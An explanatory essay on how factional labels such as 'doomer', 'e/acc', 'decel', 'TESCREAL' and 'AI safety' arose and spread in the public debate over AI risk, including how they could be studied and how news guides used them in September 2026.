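# How factional labels shape the debate over AI risk

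## What the labels are and how their effects can be studied

People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort one another into camps with names such as "doomer", "accelerationist", "AI safety" and "AI ethics". These names are factional labels, which assign a person to a side in a dispute rather than state what the person believes. For example, calling Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, a "doomer" labels him, while saying that he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20% describes a belief that anyone can check against what he has said.

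These labels reached a very large public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views on the social network X. Two news guides published later that month divide the factions differently. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes two warring camps and a cautious middle. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices. Among earlier guides, *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, lists doomsayers, reformers (who care about present injustices) and warriors (who care about national security). *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, lists accelerationists, doomers,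 cheerleaders and skeptics. There may be no correct number of factions, since the count depends on which disagreements the writer thinks are important.

### The names in use

| Label | What it normally means | Who mostly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe | Opponents and journalists, now and then the people themselves |
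| Booster | Someone who promotes AI and expects great benefits from it | Critics and journalists |
| Accelerationist | Someone who wants AI developed faster; "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) is the online movement of that name | Members and outsiders |
| Decel | Short for "decelerationist": a taunt for someone who would slow technology down | Accelerationists |
| AI safety | Research and advocacy on preventing harm from AI, often harm from loss of control | People in the field and outsiders |
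| AI ethics | Research and advocacy on fairness, accountability and harms from AI systems already in use | People in the field and outsiders |
| TESCREAL | An acronym by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres for seven futurist movements that they treat as one bundle | Critics of those movements |
| Sceptic | Someone who doubts large claims about AI, whether about its powers or its dangers | Often the sceptics themselves |
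| Denier | A hostile name for someone who dismisses the risk, on the model of "climate change denier" | People worried about the risk |

Some of these labels have less fixed meanings than a one-line definition suggests. "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, and its scope is still disputed. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to reserving "safety" for extinction, because a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it misjudges. Two of the movements inside TESCREAL are effective altruism, which aims to do the most good with the resources available, and longtermism, which gives people in the far future equal moral weight. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas find it odd to call only the critics of these movements the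 "ethics" camp, since both movements are positions in moral philosophy.

"Sceptic" can also mislead because a reader might expect an AI sceptic to be relaxed about AI. Internet of Bugs adopts the label to mean that AI is harming people now, through disinformation and faulty facial recognition, among other things.

### A proposition, a policy and a group

A label such as "doomer" conflates propositions, policies and groups. A proposition is a claim that may be true or false, such as "AI could cause human extinction". A policy is something a person wants done, such as "slow AI development". A group is a set of people with ties to one another.

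In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen offers a usable test for what counts as a group. Its members see AI as more than a new product or a day job, share core assumptions, feel camaraderie, and have some common infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or forums. Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, and discloses this. Some well-known positions have no such group behind them. For example, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was. Their essay is a standard reference point, but Justen finds nobody hosting conferences or lobbying for its position.

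With "doomer", even the proposition is several propositions. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry written by people who want to reduce AI risk, separates three views that can earn someone the name:

- Extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies hold this.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold this.
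- Extinction is inevitable and there is no point in trying. This is what "doomer" often means in arguments about climate change, and few people take this view of AI.

People in the field use "p(doom)", half as a joke, for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. eNCA puts all three under the heading "doomers", so the label covers both people who think humanity will probably be fine and people who think it will almost certainly die.

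The numbers also don't all measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, a wider term that covers any permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A person could, without contradiction, put extinction at 5% and permanent loss of control at 40%. Amodei's 25%, as quoted by Axios, was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Sources also report different estimates for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%.

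Some definitions add a policy position. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes doomers as people who often put p(doom) above 95% and think the only way to avoid catastrophe is to stop all dangerous types of advanced AI research until someone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. That definition includes Yudkowsky but excludes Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI systems.

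A person's p(doom) doesn't determine which policy they should favor, so the policy part of the definition of "doomer" adds a separate condition. Suppose slowing development would lower the chance of catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the delay itself would cause a loss C (from cures that come late, for example). On a simple expected-value calculation, slowing down is worthwhile when Δp × L is greater than C. The person's p(doom) affects this condition only by limiting how large Δp can be. Someone at 50% who believes that slowing down would change nothing has a Δp of zero, while someone at 2% who believes a pause would halve the danger has a Δp of one percentage point, which may be enough to justify a pause if the loss is human extinction.

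Some people do hold these positions. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a 2025 radio report, Kaste interviewed Jonathan Liu, an app developer at a San Francisco demo night, who gave a p(doom) of around 50%, smiled, and said "there's nothing we can do about it". In the same report, the economist James Miller says a company head might reason that if a superhuman AI is going to kill everyone and they don't build it, someone else will, perhaps a week later. *The Economics of p(doom)* noted in 2025 that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all mentioned figures of roughly 10–25% while their companies kept developing AI.

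People can also want AI building to stop for reasons other than extinction, and even think extinction talk is nonsense. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. In a 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, who follows the AI factions, Qureshi discusses "AI populists", who see AI as another case of corporate elites concentrating power and who protest and vote against data centres.

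People can also belong to the group without holding the beliefs attributed to it. At the University of California, Berkeley, Kaste talked to two members of a student club devoted to AI safety. One worried mainly that AI was automating students' thinking. The other thought doom was possible but not the most likely outcome. Two students are too few to generalize from, but their views conflict with the description by Schneier and Sanders, who wrote of the doomsayers, "These are the AI safety people". Campaigners don't fully agree on their aims either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found some who want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI and others who want the public to realize that the time to act may be running out.

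Factional labels depend heavily on the labeller's judgment. Amodei and Altman, both chief executives, endorsed a 2023 statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But eNCA counts Amodei among the doomers and puts Altman's company in the cautious middle.

The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed a vocabulary, reproduced by AISafety.info, that separates these things. It calls people with a p(doom) under 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those at about 2–20% "AGI-wary", those at 20–80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever humans can. Separate terms describe whether and when a person thinks anyone should build AGI. The cutoffs between bands are arbitrary (Amodei's 10–25% straddles two of them), and AISafety.info acknowledges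 that no alternative to "doomer" has caught on.

### Self-chosen and imposed names

Members of a group choose some labels for themselves, and outsiders impose others. "E/acc" is clearly self-chosen, since supporters put it in their own social media profiles, while "decel" is clearly imposed. "Doomer" is mostly imposed. TechTarget reports that people use it more often as a pejorative than as a self-label, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of an article for *MIT Technology Review*, acknowledges that many of its subjects would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety.

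Not everyone likes that preferred name either. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Kaste that "safety is for seat belts", and that people in a car heading for a cliff should be talking about stopping.

Whether people chose a label themselves or others gave it to them matters when someone treats the label as evidence. If a person writes "e/acc" in a profile, that is decent evidence of what they like and whom they associate with. If a stranger calls a researcher a decel, that is better evidence about the stranger than about the researcher. But usage changes. Some people worried about AI call themselves doomers, as a joke or for brevity, and others use the word without hostility because it is short and people know roughly whom it means. So the word alone seldom shows whether a speaker intends an insult.

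### Two kinds of polarization

Issue polarization is the distance between groups in what they believe or want. Affective polarization is warmth towards one's own group combined with dislike of the opposing one. To measure issue polarization, researchers might ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is and compare the groups' average answers. To measure affective polarization, political scientists often have people rate each group on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50, whatever either side thinks about AI.

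Hostility and disagreement don't always go together. In Justen's account, Yudkowsky's circle and the network around Coefficient Giving both expect very powerful AI within about a decade and fear that it will end badly, but they have "open wounds" and persistently attack each other online. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree deeply with the team behind "AI 2027", a forecast in which AI races ahead of human control, yet the two sides wrote a piece together about where they agree and where they don't. These are anecdotes, and no one involved was surveyed about their feelings toward the other side, but they suggest that a bitter quarrel is poor evidence of a wide disagreement.

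Researchers who study labels therefore need to decide in advance which kind of polarization a label might worsen. The word "doomer" might make readers like a speaker less without changing their estimate of the risk.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Discourse analysis examines who applies a word such as "doomer" to whom, in what company and for what purpose. It is the natural method for studying boundary work, the effort to draw a line between real experts and everyone else. Bristow and colleagues do something close to it when they argue that "near term", as a description of present harms, can belittle the people who work on them as short-sighted, while "long term" flatters those who adopt it as far-sighted. This is a careful reading of what the words may imply, but analysing texts cannot show whether ordinary readers hear the implication.

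Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they believe without mentioning any label, so surveys are the best way to check whether people who share a label also share a view. They are less useful for finding out what causes those views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, worried people may seek out the arguments, or friends may supply both the reading and the worry. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Averages can also hide wide disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, while individual answers ranged from almost zero to near certainty.

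Network studies record who works with whom, for example by counting co-authored papers. A common measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same category. The raw share can overstate the division between camps, because some links fall within a camp by chance. If 80% of the researchers in a field belong to one camp and 20% to the other, and they choose partners at random, about 68% of the links will fall within a camp (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Only the excess over that baseline needs explaining, and the reason may simply be that people tend to write papers with nearby colleagues who trained in the same discipline. The measure can also be circular, because somebody has to decide which researchers count as "safety" and which as "ethics" before counting the links.

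None of these methods isolates the effect of a label. The people whom journalists call doomers also differ from other speakers in what they claim, how they argue and how well known they are, so any lower public trust in them may have nothing to do with the label. A randomized experiment removes those differences by showing readers the same statement about AI risk, attributed at random to "an AI doomer" or "an AI researcher". With enough readers, a gap in average trust between the two groups must come from the attribution. It would still be unclear whether "doomer" lowered trust or "researcher" raised it, so a good design includes a third group that sees the statement with no description of the speaker.

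An experiment of this kind gives clear results, but under conditions unlike everyday use. Volunteers see the word once, in a questionnaire, without a named speaker, whereas people outside the laboratory meet it hundreds of times, often from someone they already trust or detest. Results for one word also generalize poorly to another. An experiment with "Democrat" and "Republican" can show that a group name can change how readers judge a claim, but American parties have had generations to build up loyalties, while "decel" has had a few years on social media.

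## How the labels were coined, adopted and rejected

### Doomer

"Doomer" is much older than the current debate about AI, and people used it to label one another from the start. The etymologist Barry Popik traces its spread to a web forum about peak oil, the theory that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then decline. On 23 February 2005, a member posted a list of favourite contributors and tagged each as a moderate, an optimist or a doomer. The member invited others to add tags "just for a bit of fun" and explained that a doomer thinks "its all over for the human race". Popik also cites a 1979 book, *The Conserver Society*, but the passage he quotes contains "zoom, doom, and gloom" rather than "doomer", so the forum post is the earliest clear use of the word.

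Members soon disagreed about what the word implied. In March 2005 one of them rejected another's description of himself as a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. In August someone posted under the title "Being a happy doomer". In September a contributor to Urban Dictionary defined doomers as people with a "faith based belief" that humanity can't solve its own problems. Within seven months "doomer" had been used as a joke, a self-chosen name and an insult, and people were confusing those who expect the worst with those who have given up.

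The word then spread to other subjects. By 2011 the blogger Garth Turner was using it for people who expected house prices to fall by 80%. According to Know Your Meme, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a cartoon character called Doomer in September 2018, a depressed, heavy-drinking 23-year-old with "no hope of career advancement". After that, "doomer" could suggest a gloomy temperament as well as a prediction of disaster.

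It is unclear who first applied the word "doomer" to AI. People in the field already used "p(doom)", which the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined in a 2009 forum comment. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) says doomers moved into the mainstream in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it may be applying the word to people whom nobody called doomers at the time. The term was in use by 9 April 2023, when Proof In Progress' *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023) called the critics of ChatGPT "AI doomers". That newsletter presented Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru together as familiar names from the AI alignment community, although Gebru is one of the harshest critics of extinction talk. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* was openly hostile and described having "no evidence and no nuance" as convenient for doomers.

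Some of the people called "doomers" accepted the label anyway. By one insider's account, staff at Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving) and in nearby offices in Berkeley used it in conversation without meaning any insult, because it described a real cluster of views. Others in the same circles wanted everyone to stop using it, and the two sides argued about it on the community's forums.

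The main argument against the word "doomer" is that it presents a belief as a trait. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have, I think catastrophe is likely" can revise that view next month, but "I'm a doomer" sounds like a fact about the speaker and creates a matching group of non-doomers. Because people's beliefs about AI tend to resemble those of their friends, the two labels soon come to refer to two social circles, and changing one's mind starts to look like changing sides. Critics of the word accept labels such as "rationalist" because being a rationalist means belonging to a community, which doesn't change quickly, whereas a forecast about AI should change quickly when the evidence does.

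Critics also complained that "doomer", besides being mostly a taunt used by outsiders, rhymes with "boomer" and has no agreed meaning. One critic had assumed that it meant a p(doom) above 80%, but heard several different definitions after asking a few people at a party. Critics proposed replacing it with "AI pessimist" or a plain description such as "people who put doom at 80% or more". On this view, the inconvenience of a longer phrase is useful because it nudges people to discuss arguments instead of each other.

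Defenders of "doomer" replied that no better short word exists. They argued that "AI pessimist" also fits Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but scornful of predictions of doom. The term also covers only one belief, when speakers often want to refer to a set of beliefs that tend to go together. They rejected "AI safety" because some of the people they wanted to describe had disowned it. One defender saw a choice between being inaccurate and being rude, and preferred to be rude. Another doubted that vocabulary mattered much, and blamed the tribalism on social media, where people post for an audience of followers.

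The reply shows that people need a short name for the cluster, so anyone who wants to retire "doomer" has to offer another one. It doesn't show that the word is harmless. Psychologists have used other nouns to test whether a noun makes a belief look more fixed than a sentence does, but neither side in this argument had data on "doomer".

Meanwhile, the word's meaning kept widening. AISafety.info notes that people occasionally use it for the view that AI will put artists out of work, or even that AI is doomed to stay at a low level. In June 2026, Salon put "AI doomerism" in the web address of an article about the AI bubble and a book by Cory Doctorow, a technology critic who wants people to decide what happens to AI.

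### E/acc and decel

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "e/acc" in a post called "Introducing effective accelerationism", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name was a jab at effective altruism, and it took the word "accelerationism" from an older body of thought, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, about speeding up technological and social change. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a post made mostly to amuse or provoke. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) came closer to a doctrine on 10 July 2022 with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out what they called a physics-first view of the movement. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

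Supporters joined by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did so, as did several company founders, many of whom didn't work on AI. Adding the tag was easy and committed them to little. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, argues that "effective altruism" and "effective accelerationism" both give people an easy way to brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders, since hardly anyone is against being effective.

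The New Atlantis observes that e/acc, a movement for speeding up, was clearer about what it opposed than about what it wanted. Its members called their opponents "decels", meaning people with a passive, overcautious attitude to the future. They used the word for safety researchers, regulators and timid employees of large technology companies alike. Studio Dirt records that some supporters later coined "safetycel", which implies that "-cel" had become an insulting suffix in its own right, probably by way of "incel".

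The taunt also misdescribed the disagreement. Jezos and his co-founder, bayeslord, both said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord complained about tweets claiming otherwise. Many so-called decels were building AI themselves. A November 2023 article gave as examples of decels Elon Musk and other signatories of that year's open letter, which asked for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but added that decels still favour building new AI and just want to be more careful. Such people and e/acc disagreed mostly about how much caution AI needs and who should enforce it, but the labels implied that one side wanted to speed AI up and the other wanted to slow it down.

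"Decel" spread beyond AI faster than "doomer" had. In October 2023, Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel* introduced it as derogatory slang from the e/acc community, then applied it to opponents of vaccines and solar power and to the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. Noahpinion conceded that most decels probably wouldn't think of themselves that way, but said their attitudes tended in that direction. Under this definition, people can be decels without wanting to slow technology down in general or having heard the word. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later applied the word to Trump, whom accelerationists had supported.

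On 29 July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed "decel" and "e/acc" on the same page. The entry defines a decel as someone who believes that new technologies are developing so fast that they are likely to cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow progress. It doesn't mark the word as an insult, so a reader who met "decel" there would take it for a neutral name for people with this belief.

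People called "decels" have objected to the label. In TodePond's *e/acc towards what?*, a writer whom accelerationists would call a decel denies wanting less acceleration and asks where everyone is supposed to be accelerating to. The labels "e/acc" and "decel" place everyone on a single line from slow to fast, which leaves no place for someone who objects to the direction.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 while drafting a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. By then the word had been in the press for about a year. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) noted in June 2023 that the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had already used or looked into it.

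The letters stand for seven movements, in roughly the order in which they appeared. Effective altruism and longtermism come last, after five others:

- Transhumanism favours using technology to extend human lives and abilities.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and creating many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism expects a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is close to extropianism.
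- Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.

Gebru and Torres argue that these seven belong together because they share members, aims and roots in eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres's paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to change the population by controlling who had children, and the second hopes to improve people through genetic engineering and similar technology. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and derive the rest of the bundle from it. They add that racist and ableist attitudes persisted, and that companies now use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"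 to avoid being held to account.

The movements overlap in membership. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, both called themselves transhumanists and helped to shape the rationalist and longtermist circles where people worry about AI. The movements also tend to imagine a future in which technology remakes humanity and its descendants spread through space. Torres therefore treats the feud between doomers and accelerationists as a family quarrel, and concludes that effective altruism and effective accelerationism have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres still held that view after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

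Torres reported that for a while in 2023 Andreessen, one of the label's targets, used it himself in his Twitter profile, which read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Writing in Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar who uses the term critically, took this as sincere, though it may have been partly a joke at the critics' expense. Either way, it is weak evidence that the seven ideologies belong together, because one accelerationist's being happy to be associated with all of them doesn't show whether an effective altruist who buys malaria nets would be.

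Ozy Brennan makes the most detailed case against the term in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, one of the movements the term covers. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be to blame for the deaths of the sick and starving. Applying one label to both men seems to overlook what they care about most.

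On its own, this objection is not very strong. People in one intellectual family can disagree bitterly, as Torres says. Brennan even agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several uncommon assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars.

Brennan's better point is that Torres uses the label to infer too easily that everyone taking part in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about AI risk but reject transhumanism. Members of these communities call refusing to follow an argument to its strangest conclusions "getting off the crazy train", and they do so at different points. Some fear AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries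 to buy malaria nets.

The way Gebru and Torres use the word makes this problem worse. They apply "TESCREAList" to people who, in their judgment, hold any or all of the seven ideologies. That covers 127 possible combinations, so a reader can't tell from the label whether someone accepts only longtermism or all seven. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them.

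Other parts of Brennan's essay are weaker. Torres objects to thought experiments in which a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths, and Brennan answers that moral philosophy is full of repugnant cases that nobody acts on. But Brennan also concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of philosophy's conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". This grants much of what worried Torres. Brennan then attacks Torres's calls to slow or stop technological innovation, asking what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That is a fair question, but it doesn't bear on whether the seven movements form a bundle.

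James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the label "TESCREAL" from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports progressive transhumanism, so he too has a stake in the name. They argue that the label works like a conspiracy theory because it connects companies, universities and charities into one malign network, ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy, and groups incompatible ideas together. They were still making this argument in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), two years after the word appeared.

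"Conspiracy theory" is also a hostile label, and it doesn't fit very well. A conspiracy theory normally claims that people are secretly coordinating, whereas Gebru and Torres mostly cite published books and publicly known funding and friendships. Readers who dislike "TESCREAL" for other reasons have defended it on this point. They say the overlaps are real and point out that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses using genetic selection to raise human intelligence.

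Hughes and Sennesh are right that evidence against the theory is too easily counted as support for it. Agreement between doomers and accelerationists is taken as evidence for the bundle, and so is conflict, which is explained as a family quarrel. Researchers could test the theory better by surveying members of each movement on which of the seven sets of ideas they accept and checking whether the answers cluster. The dispute has instead relied mainly on quotations from famous members, who are the most likely to hold several of these views at once.

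Torres has responded to the broader complaint that the term is unfair. The philosopher Seth Lazar called it "highly polemical" and said that it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", but this reply does not address the strands Lazar said were missing.

A further weakness of the argument from roots is that almost anyone can use it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* uses it against Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of secular religion to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if both genealogies are accurate, neither shows that a present-day belief is false. An idea's ancestry can be a reason to check it for inherited prejudice, but doesn't by itself show that the prejudice is there.

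### AI safety

"AI safety" started as a name for a kind of work, and for years few people outside the field cared about it. The New Atlantis calls it a cottage research field championed by rationalists and effective altruists, and notes that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, began to focus on the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues brought the phrase to a wider research audience with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. "Safety" in that sense could cover anything from broken vases to human extinction, and people concerned with either could share conferences and funding.

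More people adopted the term "AI safety" after ChatGPT's release. Tristan Harris, known for criticizing social media, became an ally of the safety researchers, and AI companies used "safety" in the names of their own teams and policies. Yudkowsky came to think that the term no longer described his subject. He complained that it now covered topics that were "short-term publishable, fundable" and congenial to the academic left, and he campaigned for "AI notkilleveryoneism" in its place. Nobody would take the new name to mean research into biased hiring software, but it was clumsy and faintly comic, and few people adopted it.

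Bristow and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that "safety" is being reserved for extinction. Both complaints can be accurate, because some speakers were broadening the word while others were narrowing it. People dispute its meaning because it sounds good and has no agreed definition.

Governments adopted the label "AI safety" and later dropped it. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States created an institute of the same name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle's department added that the institute would not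 focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle said its work would not change.

Those statements are not entirely consistent. The institute's founding plans had included the effects of AI on society, such as biased outputs, so the government was narrowing the official remit even if most of the staff carried on as before. The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had dismissed hand-wringing about safety. The government did not give that as a reason, and the timing can't prove that it was one.

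The American change was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security for too long, and that the new centre would support American innovation. Yet its assigned tasks still included testing AI systems for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which its predecessor had also worked on. His stated reason therefore explains the new name better than the centre's work. Neither government had stopped testing for catastrophic misuse when it changed its institute's name.

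### Why the names change, and the case for keeping them

"Doomer", "e/acc", "decel" and "TESCREAL" all began as ways of sorting people. Members of the peak-oil forum used "doomer" to distinguish pessimists from moderates, Jezos used "e/acc" to tease effective altruists, and Gebru and Torres used "TESCREAL" to argue that apparent rivals belonged together. "AI safety" named a subject, which may be why governments could use it in the names of their offices.

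Once a label is in circulation, nobody controls whom it covers. Speakers often apply it to people its original users never had in mind, as when someone calls Gebru an AI doomer or an opponent of solar panels a decel. Each extension makes general claims about the group harder to check. "Doomers want to stop AI research" is roughly true of Yudkowsky's circle, but false or meaningless once the word includes people who expect AI to disappoint.

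Whether people reclaim an imposed name probably depends on what it implies about them. Andreessen could call himself a "TESCREAList" at little risk, because being known for grand hopes about new technology does little harm to someone who invests in it. "Doomer" is more awkward for campaigners, who are asking people to act, because it suggests despair to anyone who remembers the cartoon. They may use it with friends but avoid it in official material. Five labels are too few to establish a rule, though, and what happens to an insult also depends on luck.

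It is harder for a group to abandon a name than for one person. Yudkowsky could stop saying "AI safety", but he couldn't make journalists, funders or even his allies say "AI notkilleveryoneism". A minister, by contrast, can quickly rename an institute because the government controls it.

People still have reason to use factional labels, because some of the alliances they name are real. The people who put "e/acc" in their profiles wanted others to find them, and those who sign the same open letters and take money from the same funders are acting together whether or not they like their collective name. One defender of the term "doomer" pointed out that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy will be talked about. A reporter who could describe only individual beliefs would have trouble explaining who was lobbying whom.

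Outsiders also need names that the members didn't choose. "Effective altruism", "effective accelerationism" and "AI safety" all flatter the people they describe, and using only self-chosen names would mean describing each group in terms that favor it.

Brennan dislikes the way Torres uses "TESCREAL" but gives the best defence of the concept, which is that it can help confused outsiders. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. Republicans and Democrats would say they disagree about nearly everything, but the peasant would notice that both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and may criticize those in charge. Neither party would think to mention this shared belief in "liberal democracy", because people who talk mostly to one another stop noticing their own assumptions. Much of the argument about AI in Silicon Valley likewise assumes that AI will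 decide the future, which many people elsewhere would want to dispute before discussing anything else. A label for that assumption helps an outsider understand why Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue so fiercely, but not which of them wants to stop AI development.

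## How news outlets, politicians and campaigns spread the labels

Within about two weeks in September 2026, many people who had never followed the AI debate came across its factional labels in news guides, headlines and political attacks. This began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X. According to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, the thread had 173 million views by 25 September.

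The following weekend, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also wanted the US government to exempt Anthropic and its competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss a coordinated slowdown, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg's coverage. Altman and Musk backed him. More than 1,000 AI lab employees had endorsed the same idea in July.

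President Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. He told reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On Monday 14 September he posted many messages dismissing the warnings as a hoax. The first guides to the camps in the AI risk debate came out the next day.

### Two camps or many

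On 15 September eNCA ran AFP's guide to the "warring camps", and Euronews published a different one by Una Hajdari with nearly the same headline. *Doomers vs boosters* (Euronews, 2026) introduces the dispute through Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense.

AFP puts Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark among the doomers. It names Andreessen, Tan, Huang, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the investor and Trump AI adviser David Sacks as the accelerationists. It describes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the cautious middle.

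The guide uses a different test for each camp. It classifies people as doomers based on what they fear, but places companies in the middle based on how they deal with Washington. Most of the accelerationists it lists oppose regulation or profit from AI's growth, but AFP's only stated reason for including LeCun is that he thinks the warnings are overblown. People can doubt that AI will kill everyone without wanting to build it faster; Gebru, for example, has the same doubt, and nobody would call her an accelerationist.

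Labeling Amodei a doomer also affects how his conduct looks. AFP notes that critics call him a hypocrite for warning about AI while selling it. That charge sounds stronger against a "doomer" than against someone who thinks AI is dangerous but worth building carefully, which is closer to Amodei's position.

AFP's scheme leaves some people out. AFP names no AI ethics researchers, mentions opponents of data centres only as a difficulty for Huang's business, and has no camp for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Musk appears in the section on doomers, as an early backer of OpenAI who distrusted Google and as a signatory of the 2023 letter, although his own company builds AI.

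McQue's guide for NPR avoids these problems by not sorting people into doomers and boosters. But a hurried reader can't use it to quickly place the next person who appears on the news. That may be an acceptable drawback, since AFP's quick classifications of LeCun and Amodei are partly wrong.

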